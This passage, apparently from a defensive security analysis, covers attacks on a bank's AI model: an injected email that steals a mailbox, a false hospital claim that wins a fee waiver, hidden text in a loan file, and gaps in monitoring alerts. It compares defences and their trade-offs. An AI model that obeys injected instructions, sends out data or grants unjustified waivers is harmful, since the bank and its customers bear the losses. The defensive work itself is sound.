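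**Waived fees.** A customer invents a hospital stay to get the bank's chatbot to waive $600 in late fees, and the bank loses the money. A limit in the payment software would cap the loss regardless of the model's output. The filter for injected instructions would probably miss the attack, because the customer makes the false claim in the chat, where customers are supposed to explain their problems.

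A loan applicant hides text in a bank statement to get a favourable recommendation from the bank's AI system. The bank bears the loss if the borrower defaults, and another applicant may be refused a loan if the bank has a fixed amount to lend. Taking credit scores directly from the credit bureau limits what the hidden text can change, and random audits can find manipulated applications that were missed. Blocking outbound connections doesn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't require sending data out.

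| Harm | Attacker | Victim | Limits the damage | Does little | Log that reveals it | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Customer | Public | Safety classifier, banking-only chat | Access controls on records | Whole conversations | Responsible-AI staff, provider |
| Malware | Customer | Other organisations | Banking-only chat, monitoring over time | Checking single messages | Each customer's requests over weeks | Security staff, provider |
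| Stolen mailbox | Outside sender | Loan officer, customers | Control of outbound data | Filter for offensive answers | Tool calls and network requests | Security and privacy staff |
| Waived fees | Customer | Bank | Limit in payment software | Filter for injected instructions | Waivers per customer | Fraud staff |
| Manipulated loan | Applicant | Bank, sometimes other applicants | Bureau data, audits | Blocking outbound connections | Original file and extracted text | Credit-risk and security staff |

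Some defences work against more than one of the five harms. Restricting the chat to banking reduces two of them, and software outside the model limits both the mailbox theft and the fee waivers. But each defence in the table fails against at least one of the other harms.

### Detection and response

Microsoft recommends logging conversations, system prompts and the model's answers. The bank would see in these logs that a customer had obtained weapon instructions, but it could miss the theft of a mailbox's contents if the loan officer's summary looked ordinary. To discover the theft, the bank also needs a record of every tool the assistant used and every outside server it contacted.

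Commercial monitoring covers some of the five harms much better than others. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) describes 15 alerts that Microsoft's service can send to security staff. They cover passwords in a model's answers, jailbreak attempts, phishing links, invisible characters, suspicious network addresses and unusual use of tools. None covers an unjustified loan recommendation or an excessive fee waiver. The alert for invisible characters would not catch white text on a white page, because the characters are ordinary.

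The severity ratings also suit the bank poorly. The service rates unusual tool use as Low, though it may be the best sign that an email has hijacked the assistant. It rates access through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, as High, but an email attacker would never trigger that alert because the request comes from the loan officer's own computer. The bank should raise the priority of tool alerts for any assistant that reads mail from strangers.

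The time available to respond also differs. If the bank pays out loans three days after approval, an audit on the second day can still prevent the loss. The bank can also reverse a waived fee. It cannot retrieve a stolen mailbox, so discovering the theft the next day helps mainly with warning customers and finding other employees who received the same email. Prevention therefore matters more in the bank's mail system than in lending, where later checks can still prevent or reverse many of the losses.

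### Conflicts between defences

Blocking all links would protect the mailbox, but customers need links to forms and payment pages. The bank can avoid much of this conflict by setting separate rules for email summaries and the chat. Email summaries could contain no links or images. In the chat, the model could choose a form from a fixed list, and ordinary software could add the link.

Human approval has a similar drawback. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 emails a day and a person spends ten seconds approving each action. That takes more than five and a half hours a day, and the person will soon approve almost everything without reading it. If the bank requires approval only for messages to new outside addresses, and there are 40 of those a day, approval takes about seven minutes. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can still try to deceive the person, but the person has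 a better chance of noticing.

Explaining each loan refusal in detail would help a dishonest applicant improve the next attempt, but US lenders must give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. A bank can tell an applicant that their income was too low without revealing how its filter detected hidden text. It should not withhold the reason for a refusal in order to keep attackers guessing.

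Complete records of emails and loan files help investigators, but they also create another copy of the customers' data that a thief could steal. The bank could keep records of tool calls longer than the text of the emails and files, and make sure the assistant cannot read either.

A defence against one harm can also increase another, as Fable 5.1 may illustrate. To limit help with hacking, Anthropic sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test without injection detectors, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful injection occurred in those requests, with none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The safeguard against misuse by users therefore seems to have made them more vulnerable to injection attacks by outsiders.

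The comparison is imperfect because the classifier may have sent the more aggressive attacks to the older model. On a separate set of recorded attacks, the two models were about equally resistant. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The bank should nonetheless test all its defences together, since separate tests of the hacking classifier and the main model would have missed this problem.

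Extra checks also take time. Mia and colleagues note that an agent may repeat them when it plans, uses a tool and verifies the result, so a delay that customers would accept once can become annoying over a long task.

### Whether architecture matters more than class

Sorting defences by harm may distract the bank from the more basic problem that one assistant does all three jobs. An email to a loan officer could instruct the assistant to send out the mailbox's contents, waive the sender's fees or recommend the sender's loan. The bank would have to anticipate all three classes of harm from the same injection.

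Recent attacks support this objection. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's memory, but she attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. Nasr and colleagues used one general method to attack defences against both jailbreaks and injected instructions.

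The surrounding system can also matter more than the filter. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and safeguards only reduced this to 57.1%.

The bank could replace its assistant with three separate ones. The mail assistant would have no access to fees or loans, the chat assistant would see only the current customer's account, and the loan assistant would see only one application at a time. Instructions injected through an email could no longer get a fee waived, even if they got past the filter and the model followed them. This change follows Microsoft's advice to assume that any model can be jailbroken and to limit the possible damage.

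Software that checks each action would limit the damage further. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which compares every tool call with rules about what the task requires. Attacks on a simulated banking agent succeeded 19.0% of the time without Progent and 1.9% with it. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, so the researchers then tried to fool that model by disguising the harmful action as a necessary step. The success rate rose to 3.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

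This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team, which works for a company that develops agent-security tools, used a small, weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. Progent did not reduce the share of banking tasks the agent completed, but it cut the share of workplace messaging tasks completed from 47.5% to 20.8%. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

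Checks on actions offer no protection when the harm is in the text itself, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. The loan assistant is meant to read what applicants send and produce a recommendation, so hidden text can change that recommendation without the assistant using a forbidden tool or sending anything outside the bank. Similarly, a chat assistant that gives a customer weapon instructions has only replied, which is the one action it is permitted to take.

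The bank should therefore separate the three jobs before it buys a better filter, because doing so reduces the damage from attacks that nobody anticipated. It would still need a safety classifier for the chat, and bureau data and audits for the loans.
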